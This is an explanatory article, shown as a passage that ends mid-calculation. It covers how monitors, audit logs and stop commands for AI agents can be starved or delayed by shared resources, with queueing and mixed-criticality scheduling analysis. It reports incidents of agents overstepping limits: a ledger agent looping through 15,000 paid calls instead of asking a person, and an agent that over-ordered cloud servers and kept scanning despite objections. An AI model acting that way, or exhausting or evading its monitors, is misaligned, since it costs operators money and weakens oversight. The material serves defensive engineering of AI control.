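# Guaranteeing computing resources for the oversight of AI agents

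## What monitors, auditors and stop commands need from shared machines

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. People who run agents also use *oversight processes* to watch or halt them. The term covers monitors that check actions, auditors that read logs, and mechanisms that halt an agent on command.

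Oversight processes often share processors, memory, model servers, a network and perhaps a model provider account with the agents they oversee. Sharing saves money and is usually harmless. But agents sometimes use more resources than usual because they have launched many subtasks at once, are stuck repeating themselves, or are doing something they should not. A check that normally takes two seconds may then take minutes, and a stop command may wait behind the work it is meant to stop. Guaranteeing resources for oversight means setting up the machines to prevent such delays, or to allow them only in ways somebody has planned for. Engineers of aircraft, spacecraft and large data centres faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and most of the methods come from them.

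### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program runs any requested tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

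Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks it to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests, and reports success. That takes four model calls and five tool calls, and a harder task can take dozens.

Each tool result is added to the prompt, so a monitor that reads the history has more to read as the session goes on. An agent affects the outside world almost entirely through its tool calls, so the natural time to check it is just before each call.

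### Monitors, auditors and the path of a stop command

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts checks on agents by whether they happen before, during or after execution. For capacity, it matters more whether the agent has to wait for a check to finish.

With a *blocking monitor*, an action takes effect only after the monitor's verdict. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. File reads and most edits inside the project folder skip the review, so the load comes mainly from shell commands and network operations. According to Anthropic, each check sends part of the transcript along with the pending action and adds a round trip.

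Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes splitting the check in two to save computing. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token (the unit of text models read and write, often a few characters). Only if the filter flags the action does the model review it again, this time reasoning in writing. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second pass cut that to 0.4%. The full pipeline also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so a monitor with all the capacity it needs can still be wrong. This design needs the least computing while agents behave, and demand rises when an agent keeps attempting dangerous commands, because each one the filter flags triggers the longer second pass.

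An *after-the-fact monitor* reads actions once they have happened. The agent does not wait for the monitor, so the monitor's delay determines how long harm can go unseen. Accuracy scores don't measure this delay. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) used 34 DevOps-Gym tasks in which a model reads an application's logs to find faults such as memory leaks. The original benchmark scored only accuracy, but this experiment fed in the logs in real time and also measured how soon the model answered. Asynchronous monitors, which can reason while more logs arrive, were about as accurate as sequential ones and significantly faster. These monitors watched ordinary software, but response time can also be measured for monitors that watch agents.

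Auditors work later still, often after an incident, and need complete records more than quick ones. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents writes each session's transcript to the local disk first and can then copy it to another location. If the agent fills that disk with its own output, the toolkit has no space to record what the agent does next. The agent must also not alter the record, and auto mode's default rules block Claude from writing to its own session transcripts.

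A stop command needs very little computation, but it must pass through several steps to take full effect. After a person or a monitor decides to stop the agent, the command crosses a network to the program running the agent's loop, which must be free to read it. That program cancels the model call in progress and ends any running tools and subagents (helper agents that the agent has started). Requests already sent to other machines may still take effect. *Stop latency* is the time from the decision until no further effect can occur. In Qoder, another coding agent, interrupts and permission decisions travel as control messages, distinct from the agent messages that carry the conversation. This separation is logical, so both kinds of message can still queue for the same connection.

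### Deadlines, and what a miss costs

Each of these processes has a *deadline*, the latest moment at which its result is still of use.

| Oversight process | What it mainly consumes | Deadline | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking monitor | Model tokens, rate limits, accelerator (GPU) time, a network round trip | Before the program gives up waiting | The agent stalls, or acts unchecked |
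| After-the-fact monitor | Processor time, memory for its backlog, tokens if it uses a model | Before the harm is past undoing | Harm continues unseen |
| Audit log | Storage, disk and network bandwidth | Before the buffer or disk fills | Records are gone for good |
| Stop command | A network path and a process free to receive it | Before the next irreversible action | The agent carries on |
| Human reviewer | Attention | Before the reviewer stops reading closely | Approval becomes a formality |

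A task's *criticality* is how much assurance it needs against failure, which is separate from how urgent it is. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter on running large services, gives the example of the suggestions that appear while a user types a search. They are useless unless they arrive immediately, yet Google readily drops them under load because losing them does little harm. An audit log, by contrast, can often reach its final store minutes late, but it must get there.

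Human attention is the hardest of these resources to add quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most actions are harmless, so that figure alone proves little, but the company also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. Auto mode reduces the demand for human attention, but an interactive session goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total, so users still get many prompts when many agents misbehave at once.

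Shortages of model capacity are easier to spot. When the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code can report the cause, which Anthropic lists as rate-limited, overloaded, server error, timed out or connection failed. None of these is a judgement about the action. On Enterprise plans and API accounts, the classifier's separate calls also count toward the customer's token usage, so the agents and the check on them draw on the same account. Long sessions cause a different shortage. Once a conversation outgrows the classifier's context window, the most text it can take in at once, the check cannot run until the program shortens the conversation, and in some sessions the decision falls to the user.

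### Why average spare capacity is no guarantee

A monitor's server can be busy only half the time and still lack room to spare, as the simplest model of a queue shows. In this model, one server handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each takes an average time S to serve. The gaps between arrivals and the service times both follow exponential distributions, so the time a job has already taken doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The utilisation, ρ = λS, is the share of time the server is busy, and it must stay below 1.

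A new request finds N others in the system on average. Each still needs S on average, and the newcomer then needs S itself, so its mean response time is R = S + NS. In the long run N = λR, because λR requests arrive while one request waits and receives service. Substituting gives R = S + ρR, and therefore

R = S / (1 − ρ).

Jain (2017), in *Analysis of A Single Queue*, lists this result with another for the slow cases: 99% of requests finish within about 4.6 times the mean. For a check that takes two seconds of work, the formulas give:

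| Utilisation | Checks per minute | Mean response | 99% finish within | Share missing a 30-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 4 s | 18 s | 0.06% |
| 90% | 27 | 20 s | 92 s | 22% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 200 s | 15 min | 86% |

Between the last two rows, a 10% increase in traffic makes the mean response time ten times as long. Utilisation includes everything the server does. If the agents' own model calls keep it 99% busy, a monitor's requests wait in the same queue as those calls, even if the monitor sends only one request in a hundred.

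Response times calculated from a daily average load understate the delays in busy hours. If the server runs at 40% load for 22 hours and at 90% for two, its daily average is 44%, for which the formula gives a response time of 3.6 seconds. During the two busy hours, a response actually takes about 20 seconds. Those hours contain a sixth of all the checks and are probably when the checks matter most.

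Real queues can be longer or shorter than the model predicts. Agents do not make requests independently. One agent that launches fifty subagents produces fifty requests together, and such bursts lengthen queues beyond what the formula gives. But an agent waiting for a verdict cannot request another, so forty agents that each submit one check at a time can never have more than forty in the queue, or about 80 seconds of work. This limit does not apply if the agents issue calls in parallel or if the monitor reviews actions after the fact. The 99% row is also a long-run average, which a queue takes many hours to reach, so a short burst at that level causes shorter delays. Above 100%, the queue keeps growing and there is no long-run average. If 40 checks a minute reach a server that can handle 30, after ten minutes 100 are waiting, and a new one needs more than three minutes to get through.

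For logs, the danger is loss rather than delay, because log records overflow a buffer just as network packets do. Jain calculates that a network gateway at 25% utilisation needs about nine buffer places to lose fewer than one packet in a million. At 90% utilisation it needs about 130.

### Priority, reservation, budget and separation

*Priority* determines which requests are served first. Google labels each request with one of four levels of criticality, and when a customer has used up its quota, a server rejects requests at one level only if it is already rejecting all those at lower levels. Any further requests that the first one triggers inherit its label automatically, because without it they would lose that protection. But priority adds no capacity, and Google still expects each service to provision enough for all the expected traffic in its top two levels. High priority also doesn't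 help a check much if the server cannot interrupt a long job already running, or if a low-priority task holds a resource the check needs.

A *reservation* is an amount of a resource per unit of time that other work cannot take. Suppose a monitor handles three checks a minute and has a fifth of the server reserved. When agents use the rest, a check that would take two seconds on the whole server takes ten, so the monitor's share is busy half the time and the mean response time is 20 seconds. That is slow, but more demand from the agents does not make it slower. Linux kernel documentation lists four ways of dividing a machine among groups of processes: weights, limits, protections and allocations. Protections and allocations are closest to reservations, and limits are budgets.

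A *budget* is the most of a resource that a task may use in a given period, enforced from outside the task. It does not reserve anything for other tasks. In Google's example, a service has 10,000 processors, but the caps for four named customers alone add up to 13,000, so every customer can stay within its budget and still leave nothing for a monitor. Budgets leave room only if they add up to less than the total and if refusing excess requests takes little computing. Google warns that an overloaded server can use most of its processor time rejecting requests. Enforcement can also lag. Claude Code checks an agent's spending against its cap after each model response arrives, so the response that exceeds the cap still completes, and subagents running at that moment spend a little more before they stop.

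*Physical separation* gives the oversight process its own machine, network link or account, which agents cannot reach and so cannot exhaust. The operator, however, pays for capacity that sits idle on most days and that nobody else can use. Separation is often partial. Claude Code's classifier requests go to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic tracks capacity per model, so an overload on a different model used by the agent need not affect the classifier. The agent and the classifier still share a provider and a connection. Recent versions can reduce the separation by having the server check actions as part of the agent's own model requests, in which case the verdict may be lost if a response breaks off early.

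### Fail open and fail closed

Some checks will fail to return a verdict under any arrangement. A system *fails open* if it lets actions proceed when the check on them is unavailable, and *fails closed* if it holds them. The choice depends on the harm an unchecked action could do and the disruption a halt would cause. Claude Code does both. It denies an action when the server returns no verdict on it, and after ten such responses in a row, auto mode stops the agent's turn. But when a subagent has finished and the classifier is unavailable to review its work, the report still goes to the parent agent, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. By then, the subagent's individual actions have already gone through the usual permission rules, including the classifier where those rules call for it.

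## How AI agents use up shared resources

Agents can exhaust a shared machine or account by doing ordinary work, repeating a failed step, or ordering far more equipment than a task needs. They can also use capacity for a purpose its owner never asked for. These causes need different remedies. For example, a daily spending cap can stop an agent that keeps repeating a failed step, but it won't prevent a two-second burst of memory use.

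### Bursts during ordinary work

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much processor time and memory coding agents use. They ran Claude Code 144 times on 111 software engineering tasks from SWE-rebench, a public collection. They ran all 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor, and 33 of them also with Claude Haiku 4.5, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Each run had its own container (an isolated environment on a shared machine) with no limit on processor time or memory. The machine had 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. They sampled processor and memory use once a second and logged the start and end of every tool call.

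The agent program needs only about 185 MB. Running tests or installing software can briefly raise that to between 500 MB and 2 GB. In the Haiku runs, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but contained 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB. In the GLM runs, tool calls took up 35.8% of the time and contained 67.3% of the bursts. The size of a burst depends on the command rather than the tool. With Haiku, one test run in twenty added more than about 500 MB, while commands for the version-control program Git added 13.5 MB on average.

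Bursts typically lasted one to two seconds, and memory use changed by as much as 2.9 GB between samples taken a second apart. The most extreme task, on a library for medical images, peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. Zheng and colleagues compare that ratio with two or three for ordinary web services, but one extreme task doesn't represent a typical agent. Sampling once a second can also miss short peaks, so the true extremes may be higher.

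Zheng and colleagues conclude that memory, not processor time, limits how many agents fit on a machine. Average processor use was 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. A machine with 128 GB of memory can hold 32 to 64 agents if each gets 2 to 4 GB to cover its peak use, and together those agents use less than 36% of the processor capacity.

That conclusion assumes the operator reserves peak memory for every agent. Few operators will want to, since an agent's memory use is near its peak less than 2% of the time. Suppose an operator instead runs a hundred agents on the machine. At rest they use 18.5 GB. On average no more than two are at their peak, which adds less than 8 GB even if every peak is as high as the worst one measured. About 80% of the machine's memory is then free. But if 29 of the agents hit such a peak in the same second, memory runs out. That would be extremely unlikely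 if the agents behaved independently, but much less so if one person launched them together on similar work. Memory peaks came about 65% of the way through a task on average, so agents that start together may well peak at about the same time.

Disk space matters too, because audit logs need it. The container images for the 111 tasks, which hold the software each task starts from, took up 456 GB before any agent had written anything.

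### Why a controller that reacts in seconds is too late

Suppose 2 GB of memory is free, and a control program checks every five seconds whether any agent is using too much. A burst of memory use that grows by 2.9 GB a second fills the free memory in 0.7 seconds, but the next check comes, on average, 2.5 seconds after the burst starts. In the meantime, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has to handle the shortage. It makes processes wait while it tries to free memory, and kills one if it can't free enough. A monitor on the same machine may be among the processes that wait, even though it didn't cause the shortage. By the next check, the burst may be over and the readings normal.

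Some existing tools are much slower than that. One that adjusts container sizes in Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, takes about a minute to act or requires a restart. Others watch the kernel's signals of memory pressure and respond within tens of milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues consider even these too slow, but that seems overstated. At 3 GB a second, memory use grows by 150 MB in 50 milliseconds, so a controller that responds that quickly can still act in time if the machine keeps a few hundred megabytes free.

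Past runs are also of little help to an operator trying to predict how much memory an agent will need. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. The number of exchanges with the model was almost unrelated to peak memory.

A fixed memory limit on each container acts in time, but it is hard to set. A limit set at peak usage leaves over 90% of the memory idle. If the limit is set at average usage, the kernel kills the agent's processes during normal test runs, and the agent can lose minutes of accumulated work. The controller that Zheng and colleagues built slows a tool call down before it kills anything. Protecting a monitor is easier because its operator usually knows roughly what it needs and can reserve that amount without predicting what the agents will do.

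### Loops

Coding agents routinely repeat commands. Zheng and colleagues counted a retry loop whenever an agent issued the same test command in three or more consecutive shell calls. They found such loops in 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks, the longest with 56 repeats. Retries took 7.4% of the time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM, and memory use sometimes grew from one attempt to the next, by as much as 502 MB.

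Most repeated actions are probably ordinary programming, in which an agent runs the tests, changes something and runs them again. A detector that raised an alarm at the third repeat would go off in almost every task, and people would soon ignore it. The number of repeats is also a poor measure of resource use, since fifty runs of a small test can use fewer resources than one call to a resource-intensive service.

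An accounting agent at a global financial-services provider got stuck in a loop that cost the company about $50,000. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants at Mandiant, and from a news story, Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). Nobody had attacked the agent. It was reconciling anomalies in a ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it used on the record failed. Instead of stopping or asking a person, the agent kept trying to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls to other services in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions.

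The figures work out to more than 250 calls a minute, at roughly $3.30 each. If the agent had made its calls one at a time, and a blocking monitor had taken two seconds to check each one, the agent could have made at most 1,800 calls in the hour, costing about $6,000 at the same price. The wait would have slowed the agent even if the monitor had approved every call.

An after-the-fact monitor does not slow the agent down in this way. At the same two seconds per call, it would have checked 1,800 of the 15,000 calls by the end of the hour and needed more than seven more hours to check the rest. If other agents shared that monitor, their actions would have waited behind the ledger agent's, and a dangerous action by one of them might have gone unnoticed until the evening.

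Churchill argues that the agent lacked a cap on calls or spending that would have stopped it before its next call. A cap would have limited the bill, but it wouldn't necessarily have protected the transactions, because a few wrong writes can do harm without reaching the cap. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and Churchill attributes the disruption to that access, not to heavy load.

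### Ordering more than the task needs

In May 2026 an agent tried to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise internet routing techniques. Lan Tian, a participant in the network, describes the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). On 9 May the agent asked an administrator to register it. It said it had a deadline the following week, when its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire.

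According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. The agent decided it needed five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second network connection, plus equipment to spread traffic among them. It planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, which a single server's connection could have handled. People in the DN42 community estimated that a rented server at $5 a month could have done the job.

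The agent then submitted its order repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of the whole set. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the bill to these repeats, which followed errors during deployment. If so, the repetition was as much a problem as the size of the order. However, Cross is not wholly reliable on the incident and mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's operator. AWS charged $6,531.30 and later cut the bill to $1,894.

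Cross also describes the agent as resisting shutdown, but the events hardly support this. The people who objected to the scan could not stop the agent. They misdirected it and tried to trap it in useless text, but it continued its task. It stopped when the operator shut it down, about a day after it started spending.

In a public cloud, an order like this mainly costs money, because the provider supplies more machines, but a company's own data centre has a fixed number of machines. The agent's first order was for 240 virtual processors, and each repeat would have been for another 240. If a monitor crashed while the agent held them, there might not be enough capacity left to restart it.

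### Resources taken for other purposes

InfoQ describes a second case, in which attackers rather than an agent ran up the bill. They extracted access keys from a server belonging to a three-person agency and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, was charged $14,000 in a single day. It had meant to use only a small, cheap model for a chatbot, at an expected cost of under $100, but the keys gave access to every model on the service.

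Stolen model access is easier to exploit than stolen servers. A thief who wants to mine cryptocurrency on stolen servers has to set them up and keep them hidden for days, whereas model access can be resold immediately. Stolen model access also threatens oversight more directly, because requests unrelated to the company's agents can use up the rate limit of a monitor on the same account. An agent pursuing its own aim would have the same effect, and the provider's usage meter would not show whether the cause was the agent, a thief or ordinary heavy use.

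### Missing limits inside the agent

Operating systems have long had defences against programs that use too much of a shared resource. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked how many of these defences AI agents have. They argue that a coding agent already does the work of an operating system, since it starts processes, manages files and loads extensions. They listed 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks, sorted into 19 groups, and looked for a counterpart to each in five widely used agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex.

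Li and colleagues gave each mechanism one of five verdicts. An *isomorphic* mechanism exists in the agent in essentially the same form. With a *degraded* one, the function exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route bypasses. They found no counterpart for *missing* mechanisms. *Mutated* mechanisms exist but behave differently, and *novel* ones have no precedent in operating systems, such as tokens, which are both a computing resource and money. Only 11 mechanisms were isomorphic, while 65 were missing.

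Li and colleagues report that all six mechanisms for resource accounting were missing. There was no token budget, and no limit on the bytes an agent writes, its memory, its open files, its network traffic or how many levels deep subagents can start further subagents. Depth matters because the number of subagents grows exponentially with each level. If an agent starts five subagents, and each new subagent does the same, there are 155 after three rounds.

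Li and colleagues argue that agents lack such limits because their designers treated the model as a cooperative part of the system, whereas operating systems acquired them because their designers assumed that a running program might be hostile. The case of the ledger agent suggests that cooperation isn't enough, since the agent caused the trouble by trying to finish its task.

The evidence for the verdicts is uneven. Li and colleagues tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms by experiment and based 84 verdicts on their own analysis of documentation and design. One experiment concerned resources and found that none of the three command-line agents tested offered a memory limit or a tool for reporting memory use. The verdict on tokens is too sweeping, since Claude Code has a spending cap.

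"Missing" also means only that something is missing inside the agent. An operator can still run the whole agent in a container with a memory limit, which protects a monitor outside the container but not one inside it. The limit also does not stop one subagent from taking memory that another needs. Stopping the agent may not free its resources immediately, because in Claude Code a process could keep running after it was reported as stopped.

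### Late monitors and starved monitors

The only reported harm from the DN42 scan and the Bedrock theft was financial. The ledger agent also disrupted its company's business. The published accounts describe oversight that was late, but not because an agent had taken a monitor's capacity.

AWS budget alerts rely on billing data, which can lag actual use by up to 24 hours. InfoQ notes that in both AWS cases the first warning came from the credit card. Extra computing power for the alerts would not have helped, because the billing data had not yet arrived. AWS's log of actions records a server launch or a model call within minutes, so an alert based on that log could have caught both incidents early.

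The value of a faster alert depends on how quickly the agent spends. The table shows each incident's average spending rate and the cost of ten minutes or a full day at that rate.

| Incident | Average spending per minute | Cost of a 10-minute delay | Cost of a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | $4.50 | $45 | $6,500 |
| Bedrock theft | $9.70 | $97 | $14,000 |
| Ledger agent | at least $830 | $8,300 | $1.2 million |

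An alert within ten minutes would have made the first two incidents trivial. The ledger agent would still have cost thousands of dollars, so an agent that can spend that fast needs a spending limit checked before each call.

The evidence that agents can deprive a monitor of computing resources is therefore indirect. It consists of the measured bursts, the absence of internal limits and the arithmetic of queues. Li and colleagues tested what happens when a monitor's model stops responding properly, whatever the cause. They exposed the permission monitors of Claude Code and Codex to five kinds of failure, including an error, a dropped connection and 100 seconds of silence. Both programs blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking is the safe outcome for that action, but in a real overload every waiting agent's check would retry in the same way, adding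 requests when the model servers had the least capacity for them.

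## Scheduling theory for work of unequal importance

Real-time scheduling theory is the mathematics of meeting deadlines on shared processors. The queueing formula used earlier for a monitor's response time assumes random arrivals and gives averages and percentages. Scheduling theory instead gives the longest possible delay, based on limits on how often each task runs and how long it can take. An operator who knows these limits for a monitor and the agents sharing its processors can work out in advance whether the monitor will ever miss a deadline.

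Nobody knows exactly how long a program can take. A task that has never needed more than eight seconds may one day need sixteen. Reserving sixteen seconds every time wastes capacity, but reserving eight risks the task not finishing in time. *Mixed-criticality scheduling* deals with this problem on machines whose tasks need different degrees of assurance. It grew out of aircraft electronics. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2026), the fourteenth and final edition of their review, covers the research from 2007 to the end of 2025.

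### Several worst-case times for one task

*Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) starts from the conjecture that the more certain engineers need to be of an upper limit on a task's running time, the larger that limit will be. For a minor task, they might use the longest time seen in ordinary tests as the limit. For a more critical task, they might write tests meant to provoke the slowest behaviour, and for the most critical, trace the paths through the code and count processor cycles.

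Vestal, who worked at the aircraft supplier Honeywell, proposed giving each task several estimates of its worst-case running time, one per level of assurance. Aviation software has levels from A, where an error could cause the loss of the aircraft, to D, where it is at worst an inconvenience. To guarantee that a level A task finishes on time, engineers use the level A estimate for every task that can delay it, but for a level D task they can use the smaller level D estimates. Guaranteeing the minor tasks therefore no longer requires enough processor time for every task to run for its most pessimistic estimate.

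Vestal tested these methods on data from three avionics systems. In one system, the enforced time limits added up to 93% of the processor's time, while the longest measured running times added up to 80.4%. Under the traditional analysis, all running times in the three systems could grow by 7% to 24% before a task might miss its deadline, compared with 20% to 76% under Vestal's methods. Vestal called the results suggestive rather than conclusive because the engineers had collected the data for other purposes and the several estimates for each task had to be constructed afterwards.

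The data provide little support for the conjecture itself. In the one system that Vestal lists task by task, the enforced limits of the four level A tasks were 15% to 19% above the measured times, while six of the seven level B tasks had margins of more than 25%. This may be because engineers test level A tasks more thoroughly and so measure longer times. Whatever the reason, a wide margin does not reliably indicate high confidence in the limit.

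Vestal also raises a question that matters more for AI agents, which is how anyone can be highly certain of the running time of software that nobody has checked carefully and that might contain an infinite loop. Avionics systems enforce a time limit from outside the software, by stopping the task when its time is up. Nobody could prove how long an agent's next test run will take, but an operator doesn't need that proof if the system stops the run when it has used its time budget.

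### Calculating the longest delay

Suppose three kinds of work share one processor. Every 10 seconds, a stop check looks for orders to halt an agent. Every 20 seconds, the agents submit a batch of tool calls. Every 40 seconds, a monitor reads what the agents have done. The stop check and the monitor each have an ordinary running time and a higher estimate for when there is more to do than usual.

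| Task | Runs every | Deadline after | Ordinary time | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop check | 10 s | 10 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Agent work | 20 s | 15 s | 10 s | none |
| Monitor | 40 s | 40 s | 8 s | 16 s |

Each task has a fixed priority, and a higher-priority task interrupts a lower-priority one as soon as it is ready to run. Tasks with shorter deadlines usually get higher priority, so the stop check comes first, then agent work, then the monitor.

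The longest delay occurs when all the tasks start at the same moment. A task's *response time* R, from its start until it finishes, is then its own running time C plus all the higher-priority work that arrives in the meantime:

R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

The sum covers every higher-priority task j, Tⱼ is the time between its runs, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of runs. R appears on both sides because a longer wait allows more interruptions. One can solve the equation by guessing a value for R and recalculating until it stops changing.

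On an ordinary day, the first estimate of the monitor's response time is the eight seconds it needs to run. Waiting for one stop check and one batch of agent work raises the estimate to 19 seconds. A second stop check arrives within those 19 seconds, which raises it to 20. Repeating the calculation with 20 seconds gives the same result, so the monitor finishes within 20 seconds, half the time it has. Agent work finishes within 12 seconds and the stop check within one.

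If the agents suddenly write much more than usual, the monitor may need its full 16 seconds, and the stop checks may also be slow. Over 40 seconds, four stop checks then need eight seconds, two batches of agent work need 20, and the monitor needs 16. This adds up to 44 seconds of work, so the monitor misses its deadline even though every agent has kept to its ten seconds.

The operator could rank the monitor above the agents, but agent work would then take 20 seconds even on an ordinary day. It would routinely miss its 15-second deadline, even though the problem this ranking guards against is rare.

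### Adaptive Mixed Criticality

In *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems* (2011), Baruah, Burns and Davis proposed *Adaptive Mixed Criticality* (AMC), a schedule that changes when a task runs long. The system starts in normal mode, where it runs every task and measures the processor time each run of a task uses. If a run uses up its ordinary time without finishing, the system switches to high mode, where only the critical tasks run and each may take as long as its high estimate. The system can return to normal mode once the processor has caught up with its work.

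A guarantee requires three calculations. In the equations below, LO marks ordinary times and HI marks high estimates. In normal mode, every task must meet its deadline:

R(LO) = C(LO) + Σ ⌈R(LO) / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(LO), over all higher-priority tasks

In high mode, only the critical tasks must:

R(HI) = C(HI) + Σ ⌈R(HI) / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(HI), over higher-priority critical tasks

The switch needs a calculation of its own, because a task caught in it has already lost time to less critical work and now has more of its own to do:

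R* = C(HI) + Σ ⌈R* / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(HI) + Σ ⌈R(LO) / Tₖ⌉ × Cₖ(LO)

Here the first sum covers higher-priority critical tasks and the second covers higher-priority tasks that are less critical. AMC gains its advantage from the second sum, which contains R(LO) instead of R*. The switch can affect a task only if it happens within R(LO) of the task's release, because after that the task would already have finished. Less critical work can therefore delay the task only during that time.

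The monitor needs at most 20 seconds in either mode alone. During the switch, it needs 34 seconds, made up of 16 for its own work, ten for one batch of agent work, and two for each of four stop checks. This is within its 40-second deadline.

The 34-second figure is a safe upper bound, and the real delay is usually shorter. If only the monitor runs long, it has used its ordinary eight seconds by second 20, which triggers the switch. The system then drops the batch of agent work due at that moment, a stop check takes one second, and the monitor finishes at second 29. The bound is higher because it assumes that every stop check is slow, even though a slow one at the start would have triggered the switch much earlier. Baruah and colleagues think an exact calculation is probably impractical because it would require checking every possible pattern of arrivals.

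AMC also needs a suitable priority order, and deadline order is not always the best. A method by the computer scientist Neil Audsley builds the order from the bottom up by finding a task that can meet its deadline in last place, putting it there, and repeating this with the rest. In the example, agent work cannot go last because it would take 20 seconds. The monitor can go last, and the method produces deadline order. With only two levels of criticality, Baruah and colleagues need at most 2n − 1 such tests for n tasks, or five in this example.

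The original rule often drops agent work unnecessarily. Suppose the agents need only three seconds in some period and the monitor needs 12. The monitor uses up its ordinary eight seconds by second 13, and AMC switches, even though without a switch the monitor would finish at second 17, well before its deadline. Bate, Burns and Davis (2022) remove much of this waste in *Analysis-Runtime Co-design for Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling*. Their version switches only when a critical task is still unfinished at R(LO), measured from when the processor last became busy with work of that task's priority or higher. In the example, R(LO) falls at second 20, so the monitor finishes first and no switch occurs. The same equations guarantee the deadlines, because they already allow for less critical work continuing until R(LO).

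In simulations with 500 sets of tasks, the change cut the number of less critical runs that the system dropped or finished late to 2.5% of the original number, and time in the degraded mode fell to 1.7%. An operator who builds such a switch should therefore watch how late the monitor is, as well as how much processor time it has used.

### Budgets for greedy agents

So far the agents have kept to ten seconds per batch. If nothing enforces that limit and a batch takes 18 seconds, the agents and the stop checks use all the processor's time. The monitor has the lowest priority, so it gets no time in its 40 seconds, even though it needs only its usual eight seconds for reading. If the limit is enforced, the batch stops after using ten seconds, and the monitor finishes by second 20 as before.

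A shared processor therefore needs both budgets and a mode switch. Budgets limit agents that take too much time. The mode switch frees time for a monitor that suddenly has twice as much to read, which budgets alone cannot do.

AMC's original rule can also handle a greedy agent, but it switches modes when any task overruns, so one greedy agent would suspend all the others. Bate and colleagues instead have the operating system abort a less critical run that exceeds its budget, and let only critical tasks trigger the switch. This is clearly better for a machine with dozens of agents, because the others keep running when one exceeds its budget.

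The budget must also limit how often work arrives. An agent that launches subagents can easily produce two ten-second batches within 20 seconds, which take as much time as one 20-second batch. In *Mixed Criticality Systems*, an earlier edition of the review, Burns and Davis (2022) write that the system must stop a task both from running longer than its stated time and from starting more often than its stated interval allows.

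The code that measures and enforces these limits is as critical as the monitor it protects. Baruah and colleagues want engineers to verify it as rigorously as the most critical task on the machine. An agent that could edit its own budget would invalidate every calculation above. The equations also assume a single processor and tasks that never wait for locks held by other tasks.

### Virtual deadlines

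Instead of using fixed priorities, a processor can follow *earliest deadline first* (EDF) and always work on the task due soonest. A task's utilisation is its running time divided by the interval between its runs. If every task's deadline equals that interval, EDF meets every deadline as long as the tasks' utilisations add up to at most 1.

This test requires relaxing the agents' deadline from 15 seconds to 20, which makes their utilisation 10/20, or 0.5. The stop check and the monitor together need 0.3 of a processor with their ordinary times and 0.6 with their high estimates. An operator who always reserves the high estimates needs 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 processors but has only one.

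If the scheduler reserves only the ordinary times, EDF may put off the monitor because its deadline is far away. If the monitor then needs 16 seconds, there may not be enough time left. *EDF with virtual deadlines*, or EDF-VD, avoids this by giving critical tasks earlier deadlines in normal mode, which it sets by multiplying their real deadlines by a factor x, less than 1. At a switch, it restores the real deadlines and drops the less critical work. The time between the virtual and real deadlines is then available for an overrun.

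Liu, Spasic and colleagues (2016), in *EDF-VD Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Systems with Degraded Quality Guarantees*, give the condition for normal mode. The factor must be at least the ordinary utilisation of the critical tasks divided by what the less critical tasks leave free:

x ≥ 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

With a factor of 0.6, the stop check gets a virtual deadline of six seconds and the monitor one of 24. For high mode, the test multiplies the agents' utilisation by x and adds the high estimates of the critical tasks:

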